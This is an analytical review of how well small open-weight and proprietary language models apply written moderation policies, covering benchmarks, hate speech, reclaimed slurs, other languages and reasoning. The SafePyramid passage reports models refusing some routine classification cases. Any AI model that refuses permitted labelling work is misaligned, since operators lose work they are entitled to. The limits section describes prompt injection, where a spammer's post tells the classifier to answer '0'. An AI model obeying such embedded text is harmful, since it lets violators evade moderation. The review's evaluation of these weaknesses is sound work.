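The Bluesky tests gave every model a definition or a policy, but a model could judge most of the posts without it. When Majumdar and colleagues varied the policy text in the prompt from 242 words of label definitions to the full 3,014 words, 95% to 96% of a model's decisions stayed the same. The few that changed mattered, because violations are rare and the more detailed prompts roughly halved the share of random posts that the models flagged. Still, a good score on such posts mostly reflects a general sense of what is offensive. An operator with unusual rules needs to know whether a small model will follow them when they conflict with that sense.

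### Why a fixed benchmark is not enough

Traditional classifiers learn a policy from labeled examples, not from its text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the usual method, in which people label thousands of examples under the policy and the classifier learns what the flagged ones have in common. If the policy changes, developers have to retrain the classifier, whereas with a language model they only have to change the prompt. OpenAI gives the example of a video-game forum that wants to find posts about cheating. "Which settings let me see through walls?" is harmless on nearly every other site, so general training about harm would not teach a classifier to flag it.

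Annotators label a public benchmark once, under one policy, so the correct answer for each text never changes. A model that ignores the prompt can score well if its training reflects a similar notion of harm. Adding policies afterwards doesn't solve this. *LPG* (2026), which introduces a guard model of the same name, uses two benchmarks that come without policies, HarmBench and WildGuardTest, and adds rules based on the benchmarks' own harm categories. A model that has learned those categories doesn't need to read the rules.

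Alibaba's guard model Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B did well at detecting harmful prompts but poorly at applying written rules. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested it on 1,400 clear-cut prompts, most of them harmful. The model caught 94.9% of the harmful ones with no false alarms, the best detection rate of any system in that test. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on DynaBench, a benchmark where each conversation comes with its own list of rules. The model caught 6 of 267 violations, although the rules were in its prompt. Some DynaBench rules, such as "Never use emojis", have nothing to do with harm, and a classifier trained on a fixed list of harms has no category for them.

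A more direct test keeps the text the same and changes the rule. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) describes one for the LPG guard model, which is supposed to apply whatever policy the operator supplies. The researchers took 200 cases that violated a rule and replaced that rule with a permissive one for the same situation. The model's verdict changed in only 7.1% of cases. The model could reliably identify the clause that applied, but its verdict hardly depended on whether that clause permitted or forbade the behaviour.

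### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-safeguard

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a version of its open-weight gpt-oss models with extra training in applying policies. Only the smaller of its two sizes, 20b, fits on a consumer graphics card. The operator puts the policy in the system message and the text to be judged in the user message. The model writes a reasoning trace and then a label. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that a policy contain instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and doesn't violate it, and a few borderline examples. Under the guide's sample spam policy, "Buy gold rings here!" is a violation, while a welcome guide for a new subscriber is not.

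The gpt-oss-safeguard models follow the design of Safety Reasoner, a tool that OpenAI uses internally and hasn't released. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two safeguard models with the untuned gpt-oss models and with gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. In the main test, which is private, each prompt contained several policies, and a model got credit for a text only if its labels were right under all of them. The other two tests used public datasets.

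| | Several policies (exact match) | 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open-weight** | | | |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| **Proprietary** | | | |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| Safety Reasoner (unreleased) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |

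A score of 43.6% looks dismal, but exact match is a harsh measure. If a model labels a text correctly under any one policy with probability a, and its errors under different policies are independent, then its chance of getting all k policies right is

$$\text{exact match} = a^k$$

A model that is right 90% of the time on each of eight policies would be right on all eight for 43% of texts if its errors were independent. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the number of policies, so eight is only an illustration. With eight policies, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and gpt-5-thinking would both be right about 90% of the time under a single policy, gpt-oss-20b 87% and Safety Reasoner 92%. The 20-point spread in the table would shrink to about 5 points. Real errors tend to cluster because a confusing text can mislead a model under several policies at once, and accuracy per policy would then be lower than these estimates.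 Exact match also doesn't distinguish missed violations from false alarms.

OpenAI describes both safeguard models as outperforming gpt-5-thinking, but the 20b model leads by only 0.4 points, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of texts. The 20b model plausibly matches gpt-5-thinking, but this result doesn't prove that it is better. If exactly one of the two was right on 30% of the texts, about 400 texts would be enough to rule out that the 20b model is more than five points worse, but it would take about 72,000 to show that it is better.

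The untuned gpt-oss-20b is 11 points behind gpt-5-thinking on the same test, even though it came close to the proprietary models on Bluesky when given a one-sentence definition. More parameters hardly help, since the untuned 120b model scores only 0.4 points higher. The extra training accounts for the rest of the gap. OpenAI doesn't say whether the test policies appeared in that training. If they did, part of the gain may come from familiarity with those policies, which wouldn't help with an operator's own rules.

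Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's best model for this task, scores almost nine points higher than the small model gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Safety Reasoner isn't for sale, so outsiders can't use it or check that figure.

The public datasets are weaker evidence because each has only one set of labels. ToxicChat consists of users' queries to an open-source chatbot, and OpenAI published the moderation set in 2022. For the moderation set, OpenAI prompted the models with its internal policies, and this may favour models it trained to apply such policies. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b is three points ahead of gpt-5-thinking on the moderation set and one point behind on ToxicChat, where the prompt was short and handwritten. The untuned 20b model trails gpt-5-thinking by one point on the moderation set and by five on ToxicChat.

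### Known limits of the model

According to OpenAI, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and gpt-oss-safeguard takes more time and computation. OpenAI found in early testing that the best policy length was 400 to 600 tokens, roughly 300 to 450 words, although the model gives reasonable results with policies of about 10,000 tokens. Adding policies to the same prompt causes small but meaningful losses in accuracy.

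Real policies are far longer than that. Majumdar and colleagues counted about 9,400 words in X's policy, 10,600 in TikTok's and 26,300 in Meta's. An operator with a policy that long has to compress it or split it into separate checks, and either step can lose exceptions that decide individual cases.

The reasoning trace is also less useful as a record than it looks. OpenAI warns that it can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy in the prompt, so a moderator still has to check even a convincing explanation against the policy.

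gpt-oss-safeguard-20b also often follows user messages that contradict its system message, and this matters more for moderation than OpenAI suggests. In one of OpenAI's tests, the user message tries to make the model write "access granted" against the system message's instructions. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b resisted 51% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 64%. In moderation, the text under review goes in the user message, so a spammer could add a line telling the model to answer "0". OpenAI considers the weakness less important for a classifier because end users don't talk to it directly, but they can still address it through their posts. The test used chat conversations, so the failure rate in moderation may be different, and an operator should measure it before relying on the model.

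### Zentropi's comparison by type of harm

In May 2026 Zentropi, a company that makes moderation models, published a wider comparison on the page for its own open-weight model, *CoPE-B-A4B*. The test covered seven types of harm. Each item paired a text with one policy and required a yes or no answer, which avoids the strictness of exact-match scoring. The table gives F1, then precision and recall in percent, for the average of all seven types and for three of them individually.

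| | Average | Hate speech | Sexual content | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 (68 / 95) | 0.91 (88 / 93) | 0.88 (82 / 95) | 0.66 (52 / 90) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.75 (65 / 95) | 0.87 (78 / 98) | 0.89 (88 / 89) | 0.51 (36 / 87) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.75 (70 / 82) | 0.84 (81 / 87) | 0.90 (91 / 89) | 0.54 (51 / 56) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.72 (65 / 88) | 0.82 (74 / 91) | 0.88 (94 / 82) | 0.51 (40 / 69) |

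Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's proprietary model, had the same average F1 as gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Claude caught more violations (95% on average, compared with 82%), but a larger share of the small model's flags were correct. An operator who sends every flag to a human reviewer might therefore prefer Claude, while one who removes posts automatically might prefer the small model.

On hate speech, GPT-5.4 had higher precision and recall than both gpt-oss models. For every 100 hateful texts, it caught 93 and raised about 13 false alarms. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 87 with 20 false alarms, and gpt-oss-20b caught 91 with 32. The problem with gpt-oss-20b, the untuned model, is therefore low precision here, and it similarly tended to flag harmless Bluesky posts as rude.

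The order reverses for sexual content, but the gap is only a few texts, which is too small to call a winner. If the test had 56 violations, which fits the published recall figures, GPT-5.4 caught 53 of them and raised about 12 false alarms, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 50 and raised about 5.

Violence is the category in which the small model falls short, because its recall is low. The figures are consistent with 39 violations, of which GPT-5.4 caught 35 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 22, at almost the same precision. McNemar's χ² for this difference is at least 8 regardless of how the two models' misses overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The untuned gpt-oss-20b caught 27, but with about 40 false alarms, compared with the safeguard model's 21. Claude caught 34, but its false alarms, about 60 in all, put its F1 below the safeguard model's. F1 is therefore a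 poor basis for choosing a model when missing violent content is unacceptable.

GPT-5.4 and the gpt-oss models in the table reasoned before answering, but Zentropi lists Claude as answering in a single pass, so Claude's score may understate its ability. Zentropi also lists Google's open-weight Gemma 4 26B as answering in a single pass. Without any special training for moderation, Gemma had an average F1 of 0.76, two points below GPT-5.4 and slightly above both 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss models.

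### Who wrote the test

CoPE-B-A4B has a higher average F1 than GPT-5.4, 0.81 against 0.78. Zentropi wrote the policies used in the test, relabelled the test set and trained CoPE-B-A4B on other policies by the same team. The lead depends on toxic speech, where CoPE-B-A4B scored 0.80 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.58. Without that category, both models average 0.81.

Zentropi notes that its toxicity policy is unusual. GPT-5.4 caught every violation, but 59% of its flags were wrong. It may have applied an ordinary notion of toxicity instead, which would be a failure to follow the policy. Alternatively, the policy may omit distinctions that CoPE-B-A4B learned from Zentropi's labels during training. Nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right, because the test texts are private. This uncertainty has less effect on the comparison between small and proprietary general models, since gpt-oss-safeguard-20b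 (0.62) and gpt-oss-20b (0.57) scored about the same as GPT-5.4 on this policy.

Feng and colleagues trained a guard model, AdaGuard, and tested it on both their own benchmark and one from the makers of a rival guard model, DynaGuard. This is a rare chance to see how much it can matter who built the test. Their own benchmark, AdaptiveSafety, uses records of what AI agents did, with between 1 and 100 rules per case. The rival benchmark is called DynaBench. The table shows how often each model correctly decided whether any rule had been broken.

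| | AdaptiveSafety | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 83.1% |

Each guard model beats the other on the test its own makers built. An 8-billion-parameter model appears to beat GPT-5.2 by 13 points on AdaptiveSafety, but the same model loses by 6 on DynaBench. The reversal was larger when the models had to name exactly which rules were broken. AdaGuard-8B led by 77.1% to 52.7% on AdaptiveSafety and trailed by 70.7% to 82.9% on DynaBench. This can happen without bad faith. As with Perspective and the toxicity benchmarks, a model does better on a test from the same source as its training data because it is familiar with that source.

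GPT-5.2's errors on AdaptiveSafety were mostly false alarms. It caught 94% of the violations but also flagged about 42% of the compliant records. The test includes the same actions under stricter and more permissive policies, so a model that judges actions by how risky they look will flag some that the policy allows.

OpenAI's test has the same weakness as AdaptiveSafety, since OpenAI made both the test and the safeguard models. Zentropi had a stake in how its own model ranked, but little in whether one OpenAI model beat another. It found gpt-oss-safeguard-20b three points behind GPT-5.4, whereas OpenAI reported a near-tie with gpt-5-thinking. Zentropi's result is therefore better evidence of how OpenAI's open and proprietary models compare, although GPT-5.4 is also newer than gpt-5-thinking.

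### An outside test with harder policies

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding outside test of gpt-oss-safeguard. Researchers from ByteDance and the University of Melbourne built 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, with three policies for each. The model has to list every rule that the conversation violates, and exact match gives credit only for a complete and correct list.

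The easiest policies have about 16 independent rules. The next level has about 29, including exceptions and conditions that change how other rules apply. In one case about privacy, a user's urgent deadline waives one rule but triggers another that requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop compiling data until a lawyer approves. The hardest policies use invented concepts in similar rules, so that a model can't rely on prior knowledge.

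| Exact match | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole policy at once** | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| **One rule at a time** | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 37.5% | 28.4% | 5.2% |

With independent rules, the 17-point gap between gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and GPT-5.5 corresponds to per-rule accuracy of roughly 94% and 96%, respectively, if errors are independent. When rules interact, the small model almost never gets the whole list right. Zhang and colleagues also used a more lenient measure, which counts wrong and missing rules as a share of all rules that either the model or the reference listed. This share rose from 19% with independent rules to 53% with exceptions and conditions for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b,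 but only from 10% to 15% for GPT-5.5.

Much of the small model's difficulty is in finding and combining the relevant rules. When the researchers asked about one rule at a time and supplied its exceptions, the small model's exact-match score at the middle level rose from 2.3% to 28.4%. An operator can do the same, but must first work out which exceptions affect which rules and then run the model about 29 times per conversation. GPT-5.5 also improved with this method and stayed 23 points ahead.

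DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model much too large for a single GPU, scored 53.8%, 30.1% and 10.6% on whole policies. These scores are close to GPT-5.5's at every level, so public weights are not what keeps small open-weight models from matching it.

Some features of the test favour the proprietary models. Language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the conversations and policies and settled the labels by majority vote. Those two models' successors may share their judgements. Human experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they checked, but the researchers didn't measure how well people do on the full task. The scores also exclude refusals. GPT-5.5 refused 7.9% of cases and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b refused 4.0%, so counting refusals as failures would narrow the gap by about three points at the easiest level. The policies are also longer than OpenAI recommends for gpt-oss-safeguard,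 although Bluesky's real policy is at least as long as many of them.

None of these objections comes close to explaining a score of 2.3% against 35.3%. They do limit what the result covers, because the researchers tested only one small model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, on whole policies. They didn't test Gemma 4, which did better than gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on Zentropi's simpler policies.

There is little evidence on the newest proprietary models. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) reports a test in which a model sorts posts into hate speech, offensive speech and normal speech under a written policy. The researchers added a playbook for interpreting the policy, which they developed with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The average F1 across the three categories was 68%. A frontier model's help with the wording clearly doesn't make such a task easy, but this score can't be compared with those of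 small models on other texts.

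## Subtle hate, reclaimed slurs and languages other than English

On the Bluesky test, which used plain English posts, gpt-oss-20b came close to the proprietary models, but it falls further behind on harder text. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) compared it with GPT-5 mini, a smaller proprietary version of GPT-5, on three English test sets that mix hateful and harmless texts. On HateCheck, a set of short test sentences, GPT-5 mini labelled 95.1% correctly and gpt-oss-20b 92.8%. On Latent Hatred, a set of tweets in which the hate is often only implied, the scores were 81.1% and 76.6%. On the paper's own benchmark, where the hostile posts contain no openly abusive language, they were 72.6% and 55.1%.

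Both models reason before answering, so this directly compares a small open-weight reasoning model with a proprietary one. The gap to the full GPT-5 may be larger.

### Hostile posts without hostile words

Su and colleagues started with about 266,000 posts and comments from public hate-speech datasets. After cleaning the data, they kept the 16,426 that more than 7 of 11 automatic classifiers flagged as hateful. DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open-weight model, reduced each one to a hostile conclusion about a group, for example that its members should be expelled, and then constructed an argument for that conclusion.

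Suppose the argument combines the rule that anything harmful should be controlled with the premise that the group harms the community. That premise follows from a belief most readers share (groups that increase crime harm the community) and a claim about the target (this group increases crime in our town). The post states only the shared belief and the claim, and the reader supplies the premise, the rule and the conclusion.

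The program generated several arguments for each conclusion and scored every step by the logarithm of its effect divided by its cost. Effect measures how strongly one statement supports the next, and cost measures how hard the step is to follow, based partly on how low a probability language models assign to the wording. Two hate-speech classifiers then screened out anything that still looked abusive. The researchers kept the best-scoring arguments for each target group and checked them by hand, which left 4,745 arguments about 28 groups.

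Each argument comes in three versions. In the first version of one example, the writer says that public institutions often ban clothing that promotes a religious ideology, and that several have rejected Muslim women's headscarves. The second version refers to the group indirectly, as "women of that faith". In the third, the writer says they have nothing against anyone's beliefs but find it telling that such garments keep getting banned.

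The table shows the percentage of posts that each system classified as hateful, which is its sensitivity. Encoders are older, smaller language models that classify text without generating any. The last column shows the drop in sensitivity from explicit to veiled posts.

| | Explicit original | Group named | Group coded | Hostility veiled | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoders (average of 3) | 57.3 | 16.8 | 11.3 | 6.8 | 50.5 |
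| Guard models (average of 3) | 70.4 | 35.1 | 37.7 | 17.8 | 52.6 |
| Small open-weight models (average of 4) | 91.1 | 65.0 | 45.0 | 26.5 | 64.6 |
| – gpt-oss-20b | 78.7 | 48.9 | 28.6 | 10.7 | 68.0 |
| – Gemma 3 4B | 97.4 | 73.5 | 56.8 | 42.0 | 55.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (large, open-weight) | 83.0 | 35.7 | 18.4 | 24.6 | 58.4 |
| GPT-5 mini (proprietary) | 91.6 | 70.4 | 49.4 | 49.8 | 41.8 |

Su and colleagues count DeepSeek-V3.1 as proprietary, so their average for proprietary models (87.3% on explicit posts and 37.2% on veiled ones) understates how well GPT-5 mini did.

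Some of the drops are partly due to how the researchers chose the posts. Six of the tested systems, or versions of them, were among the 11 classifiers that selected the explicit posts, which raises those systems' scores in the first column. Two encoder classifiers screened the subtle posts, so those that remained were ones encoders tend to miss. Neither problem affects the comparison between gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5 mini, because neither model took part in the selection.

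The table also leaves out false alarms, but the accuracy figures at the start of this section include harmless posts. Those figures and the published F1 scores are consistent with a test split evenly between veiled hostile posts and non-hostile ones. If the test was split that way, GPT-5 mini caught 50% of the hostile posts and wrongly flagged about 5% of the others, while gpt-oss-20b caught 11% and wrongly flagged about 0.5%.

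gpt-oss-20b is much more cautious about flagging posts than GPT-5 mini, so a lower threshold might remove part of its deficit. If the model's underlying scores for hostile and harmless posts follow two bell curves of equal width, allowing it as many false alarms as GPT-5 mini would raise its sensitivity to roughly 36%. This estimate is rough because it depends on very few false alarms, but it suggests a real gap of perhaps 14 points would remain.

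Gemma 3 4B caught more hostile posts than GPT-5 mini in every column but the last. Su and colleagues didn't report Gemma's false alarms, so it may flag more posts overall, hostile or not.

No classifier should be expected to score 100% on the subtle posts. Three annotators checked 500 arguments in all three versions, and a majority found a hostile message in 85% of the posts that name the group, 76% of the coded ones and 64% of the veiled ones. A classifier that agreed perfectly with these annotators would therefore score 64% on the veiled posts. Whether a platform should remove such posts also depends on its policy. They are written to avoid explicit violations, and a model is right to allow the headscarf post if the policy permits arguments about religious dress.

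The size of the gap depends on which group a post targets. Among posts that name the group, GPT-5 mini led gpt-oss-20b by 48 points on those targeting men and by 29 points on those targeting gay men and lesbians.

Su and colleagues argue that models miss subtle hate because they don't reconstruct the missing steps of the argument. When the researchers added the unstated premise to the veiled posts, the sensitivity of Alibaba's Qwen3 4B rose from 23.0% to 92.4%. But the premise is itself an open claim that the group is harmful, so the model may only have recognised the open hostility they had added. A better test would have the model work out the premise on its own and include harmless posts.

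### Slurs used by the people they target

Reclaimed slurs pose the opposite problem from subtle hate, because the text looks abusive but may not be. Members of a group sometimes use a slur for their own group to express pride or friendship, and a classifier that flags the word alone will silence people the policy is meant to protect.

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight systems on 300 English posts, 100 for each of three slurs (the n-word, the f-word and the b-word). At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. By majority vote, they judged the slur to be reclaimed in about 59% of the posts.

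The audit paired four moderation models with general models: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation with GPT-4o, Meta's Llama Guard 3 with Llama 3.1 8B, Google's ShieldGemma with Gemma 2 9B, and WildGuard with WildLlama, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. All eight date from 2024 or earlier, and none is a reasoning model. The audit can therefore suggest where a gap might lie between small open-weight reasoning models and current proprietary ones, but it can't show whether there is one.

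Models built for moderation did not consistently recognise reclaimed slurs better than general-purpose models. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, but GPT-4o did slightly better than Omni-Moderation, and Llama Guard 3 and Llama 3.1 were practically tied. WildGuard flagged every post with a reclaimed slur as harmful. It was designed to screen requests to chatbots, so this result is little evidence of how well it does that.

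The proprietary models had no great advantage at recognizing reclaimed slurs. With a basic prompt, no system was more accurate than a program that always answers "reclaimed", which would be right 59% of the time. Agreement with the community's majority, measured by Cohen's kappa, never exceeded 0.30 across all three slurs. For the n-word, agreement was below chance for nearly every system.

A longer prompt that defined reclaimed and derogatory use helped GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 but made Llama 3.1 and WildLlama worse, so the effect didn't split neatly between open and proprietary models. The longer prompt also told the models to assume that the author belonged to the group, though Chance and Chang treat it as a test of definitions. The annotators had worked under that assumption from the start, but the basic prompt left it out. Some of the improvement may therefore come from giving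 the models the same assumption as the annotators. On a real platform, the moderator often doesn't know who the author is.

For ShieldGemma, the researchers instead added a sentence to its policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But its violation scores also fell for derogatory posts, by about half as much as for reclaimed ones, so the change makes it more likely to miss real abuse.

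Model error explains only part of the low agreement. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Chang and five others, 2026), which introduced the 300 posts, found that members of the same community disagree about these uses, so their judgements alone don't yield a reliable set of labels.

### Other languages

*MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a competition on reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs in Italian, Spanish and English. Most of the 19 teams trained encoders on labelled examples. The one system built on a proprietary model used Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku with a database of reclaimed terms. When the systems saw only the post, this system came first in English but ninth of 19 entries in Spanish and 22nd of 24 in Italian.

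Claude's win in English is weak evidence that it is better. Its F1, averaged over reclaimed and other uses, was 0.642, compared with 0.633 for the runner-up, and the test contained only about 60 reclaimed posts. Annotators also agreed least on the English posts.

The organisers conclude that open-weight language models still don't perform reliably on this task, but only three teams used them. One fine-tuned a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, another trained its own model from scratch on a small amount of text, and the third came second in English. These results don't directly compare small reasoning models with proprietary ones.

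In European Portuguese, three open-weight models did better than a proprietary one. In *Cost-Effective Hate Speech Detection in Portuguese Using Lightweight LLMs*, Cardoso, Ribeiro and Batista (2026) tested seven models on 1,630 Twitter and YouTube posts that psychologists and linguists had labelled. They asked each model 29 separate yes-or-no questions about each post, such as whether it expressed hate indirectly or used irony. Six of the models were open-weight, with 3 to 27 billion parameters, and the seventh was Google's proprietary Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, whose size is undisclosed.

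Mistral Small 3.2 24B, Gemma 3 27B and Microsoft's Phi-4 14B performed best, while Gemini's results were moderate. Gemma and Phi-4 caught many true cases but raised many false alarms. Mistral Small was more selective but missed more true cases. Most of the 29 labels are rare, so accuracy is a poor guide to performance. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had the highest accuracy, but its F1 was so low that the researchers dropped it from the detailed analysis.

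The study provides only limited evidence of how small reasoning models would compare with the best proprietary ones. None of its models is a reasoning model, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was a budget product, priced per word close to Mistral Small, so beating it is little evidence of how a model would compare with stronger proprietary ones.

A stronger proprietary model came out ahead on Southeast Asian languages. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models, OpenAI's proprietary reasoning model o3, Google's Gemini and DeepSeek on short sentences in eight languages and varieties. Native speakers had checked each sentence. The table gives F1 for o3, Gemini and Gemma, which was the strongest open-weight model in most of the languages. The last column shows Gemma after fine-tuning (further training) on labelled social media posts.

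| | o3 | Gemini | Gemma | Gemma, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 89.0 | 84.6 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| Malay | 85.9 | 80.3 | 77.7 | 78.3 |
| Mandarin | 83.3 | 74.8 | 77.0 | 65.0 |
| Singlish (Singapore English) | 83.1 | 79.9 | 74.5 | 86.2 |
| Tagalog | 82.6 | 78.5 | 77.3 | 80.3 |
| Tamil | 86.0 | 81.1 | 78.4 | 81.3 |
| Thai | 80.2 | 76.5 | 76.6 | 82.3 |
| Vietnamese | 87.6 | 79.8 | 83.1 | 88.7 |

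Without fine-tuning, Gemma trailed o3 by 4 to 9 points. The gap was among the largest in Singlish, a variety of English, and smallest in Thai, so it doesn't simply grow with distance from English. Ng and colleagues describe Gemma as instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow instructions. The gap may therefore reflect o3's reasoning as well as the difference in size, so the test only suggests where a small reasoning model might fall short.

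Gemma did much worse on a second set of sentences, which a language model had written in a more colloquial style. It scored 18 points below o3 in Indonesian and 24 below in Tamil. Seagem, an open-weight model with extra training on text from the region, stayed within about 5 points of o3 in both languages. These sentences are less reliable, since only 72% of a checked sample met every quality standard. Still, the results suggest that regional training can matter more than a high score on less colloquial test sentences.

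Most of the models had trouble with sentences that quote or mention hate to condemn it. As with reclaimed slurs, the words are hateful but the purpose is the opposite. Fine-tuning helped, but several models still did worse than chance on them.

Fine-tuning put Gemma ahead of o3 in Singlish, Thai and Vietnamese, but in Mandarin Gemma lost 12 points. The Mandarin test includes disguised spellings, such as characters split into their parts, and Ng and colleagues suspect that the training posts contained too few of them. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) also found that fine-tuning helped across 14 languages, with fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 4 outperforming every model given only instructions.

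## Experiments that switch reasoning on and off

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 outperformed Gemma at detecting hate speech in Southeast Asian languages. On Bluesky, the proprietary reasoning models caught more threats than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason. Neither result shows what reasoning contributes, because the models also differed in other ways, such as size, age and training data.

Researchers can isolate the effect of reasoning by having one trained model label the same texts with and without a reasoning trace. This measures how writing the trace changes that model's answers. A developer deciding whether to train a model to reason needs instead to compare two copies of one base model trained on the same examples, one with traces and labels and the other with labels alone.

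Comparing different models can give a different answer from switching reasoning on and off in the same model. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) measured how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones on general benchmarks. In all four comparisons that used the same weights, confidence was more informative with reasoning off. But averaged across different models, the reasoning models did very slightly better on this measure.

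### Better accuracy, worse recall under a strict limit

Chegini and colleagues tested open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, with reasoning switched on and off. The models classified prompts and AI answers as safe or unsafe on nine test sets, and checked whether an answer agrees with a source text on six test sets. QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 reason by default, so the researchers switched reasoning off by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section. They prompted ordinary Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models to give either reasoning and a label or only a label. In both modes, the researchers wrote the answer up to the label, then measured the probability the model assigned to the label.

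The table gives averages over the nine safety test sets, in percent. The last row shows the Llama model that the researchers fine-tuned on the GuardReasoner data.

| | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning on | Recall at 1% false positives, off | Recall at 1% false positives, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 54.5 | 65.8 | 21.7 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0 | 77.7 | 31.8 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.6 | 78.9 | 33.5 | 21.7 |
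| Qwen2.5 14B | 79.4 | 81.9 | 32.6 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 80.5 | 81.8 | 36.1 | 24.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 76.9 | 80.6 | 40.0 | 13.8 |

Reasoning raised accuracy in five of the six rows and lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate in all of them. The loss shrinks as the allowed false positive rate rises. For Qwen2.5 32B, recall fell by 12 points at 1%, 5 points at 5% and not at all at 15%. Whether reasoning helps therefore depends on how many false alarms an operator can tolerate.

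The gain in accuracy also overstates how much reasoning helps, because accuracy depends on where the default threshold falls. In Llama 3 1B, reasoning added 11 points of accuracy but made the model worse at telling violations from harmless texts. Given one random text of each kind, the model scored the violation higher about 80% of the time without reasoning and 73% with it. An operator could probably have gotten much of the accuracy gain by moving the threshold instead. For Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, the rate at which the violation scored higher differed by less than half a point between the two modes.

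Even the best result in the table, 40.0%, means missing three violations in five. Chegini and colleagues tested no proprietary models, so it isn't known whether those do better under such a strict limit.

The fine-tuned model lost 26 points, but the same model lost only 2 before training, so most of the loss appeared during training. The training data probably explain this. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) made the traces in *GuardReasoner* by giving GPT-4o each text with its correct label and asking for the reasoning steps in between. A model trained on such data, where the label always agrees with the trace, will tend to repeat the trace's conclusion with near certainty, even when that conclusion is wrong.

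Chegini and colleagues describe the loss of recall as consistent across models and datasets, but their appendix contains exceptions. For example, Qwen2.5 14B caught 52% of the harmful prompts in WildGuardTest with reasoning and 44% without. Some of the test sets are also too small for a 1% limit on false alarms. XSTest has 446 answers, of which about 368 are harmless, judging by the published recall figures. The limit therefore allows only three false alarms, and the threshold depends on a single harmless answer. With reasoning on, the fine-tuned model caught 97.4% of the violations in XSTest at its default threshold and none at the threshold set by the 1% limit.

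### Why the errors are hard to filter out

Raising a threshold removes false alarms without missing many more violations only if the false alarms score lower than most violations. Suppose a model wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 harmless texts. If those 50 score between 0.5 and 0.7 and most violations score higher, a threshold of 0.7 removes the false alarms and still catches most violations. If the 50 score 0.99, as most violations do, any threshold that removes 40 of them will also miss most of the violations.

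When the fine-tuned Llama model reasons, most of its scores lie below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those for texts it misclassifies. Without reasoning, many more scores fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and its errors tend to be in that range.

To find out when the certainty arises, Chegini and colleagues stopped the trace after every token, forced an answer and recorded the probability of "Unsafe". For one harmless prompt, that probability rose from 9% at the start to 99% at the end. Averages over many false alarms rose similarly in several models. The researchers chose texts that the model ended up flagging, so every score had to finish above 50%. This makes some rise inevitable, but it doesn't explain why the scores reached nearly 100%.

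A little probability theory shows why a trace has this effect. Write x for the text and r for a trace. The model's overall probability of answering "Unsafe" is an average over all the traces it might write:

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(\text{unsafe} \mid x, r)$$

If six traces in ten would end with the verdict that a post is a violation, the left-hand side is about 0.6, which indicates a doubtful case. But the operator sees the score after one trace, P(unsafe | x, r), which is close to 0 or 1 because the trace already supports one answer.

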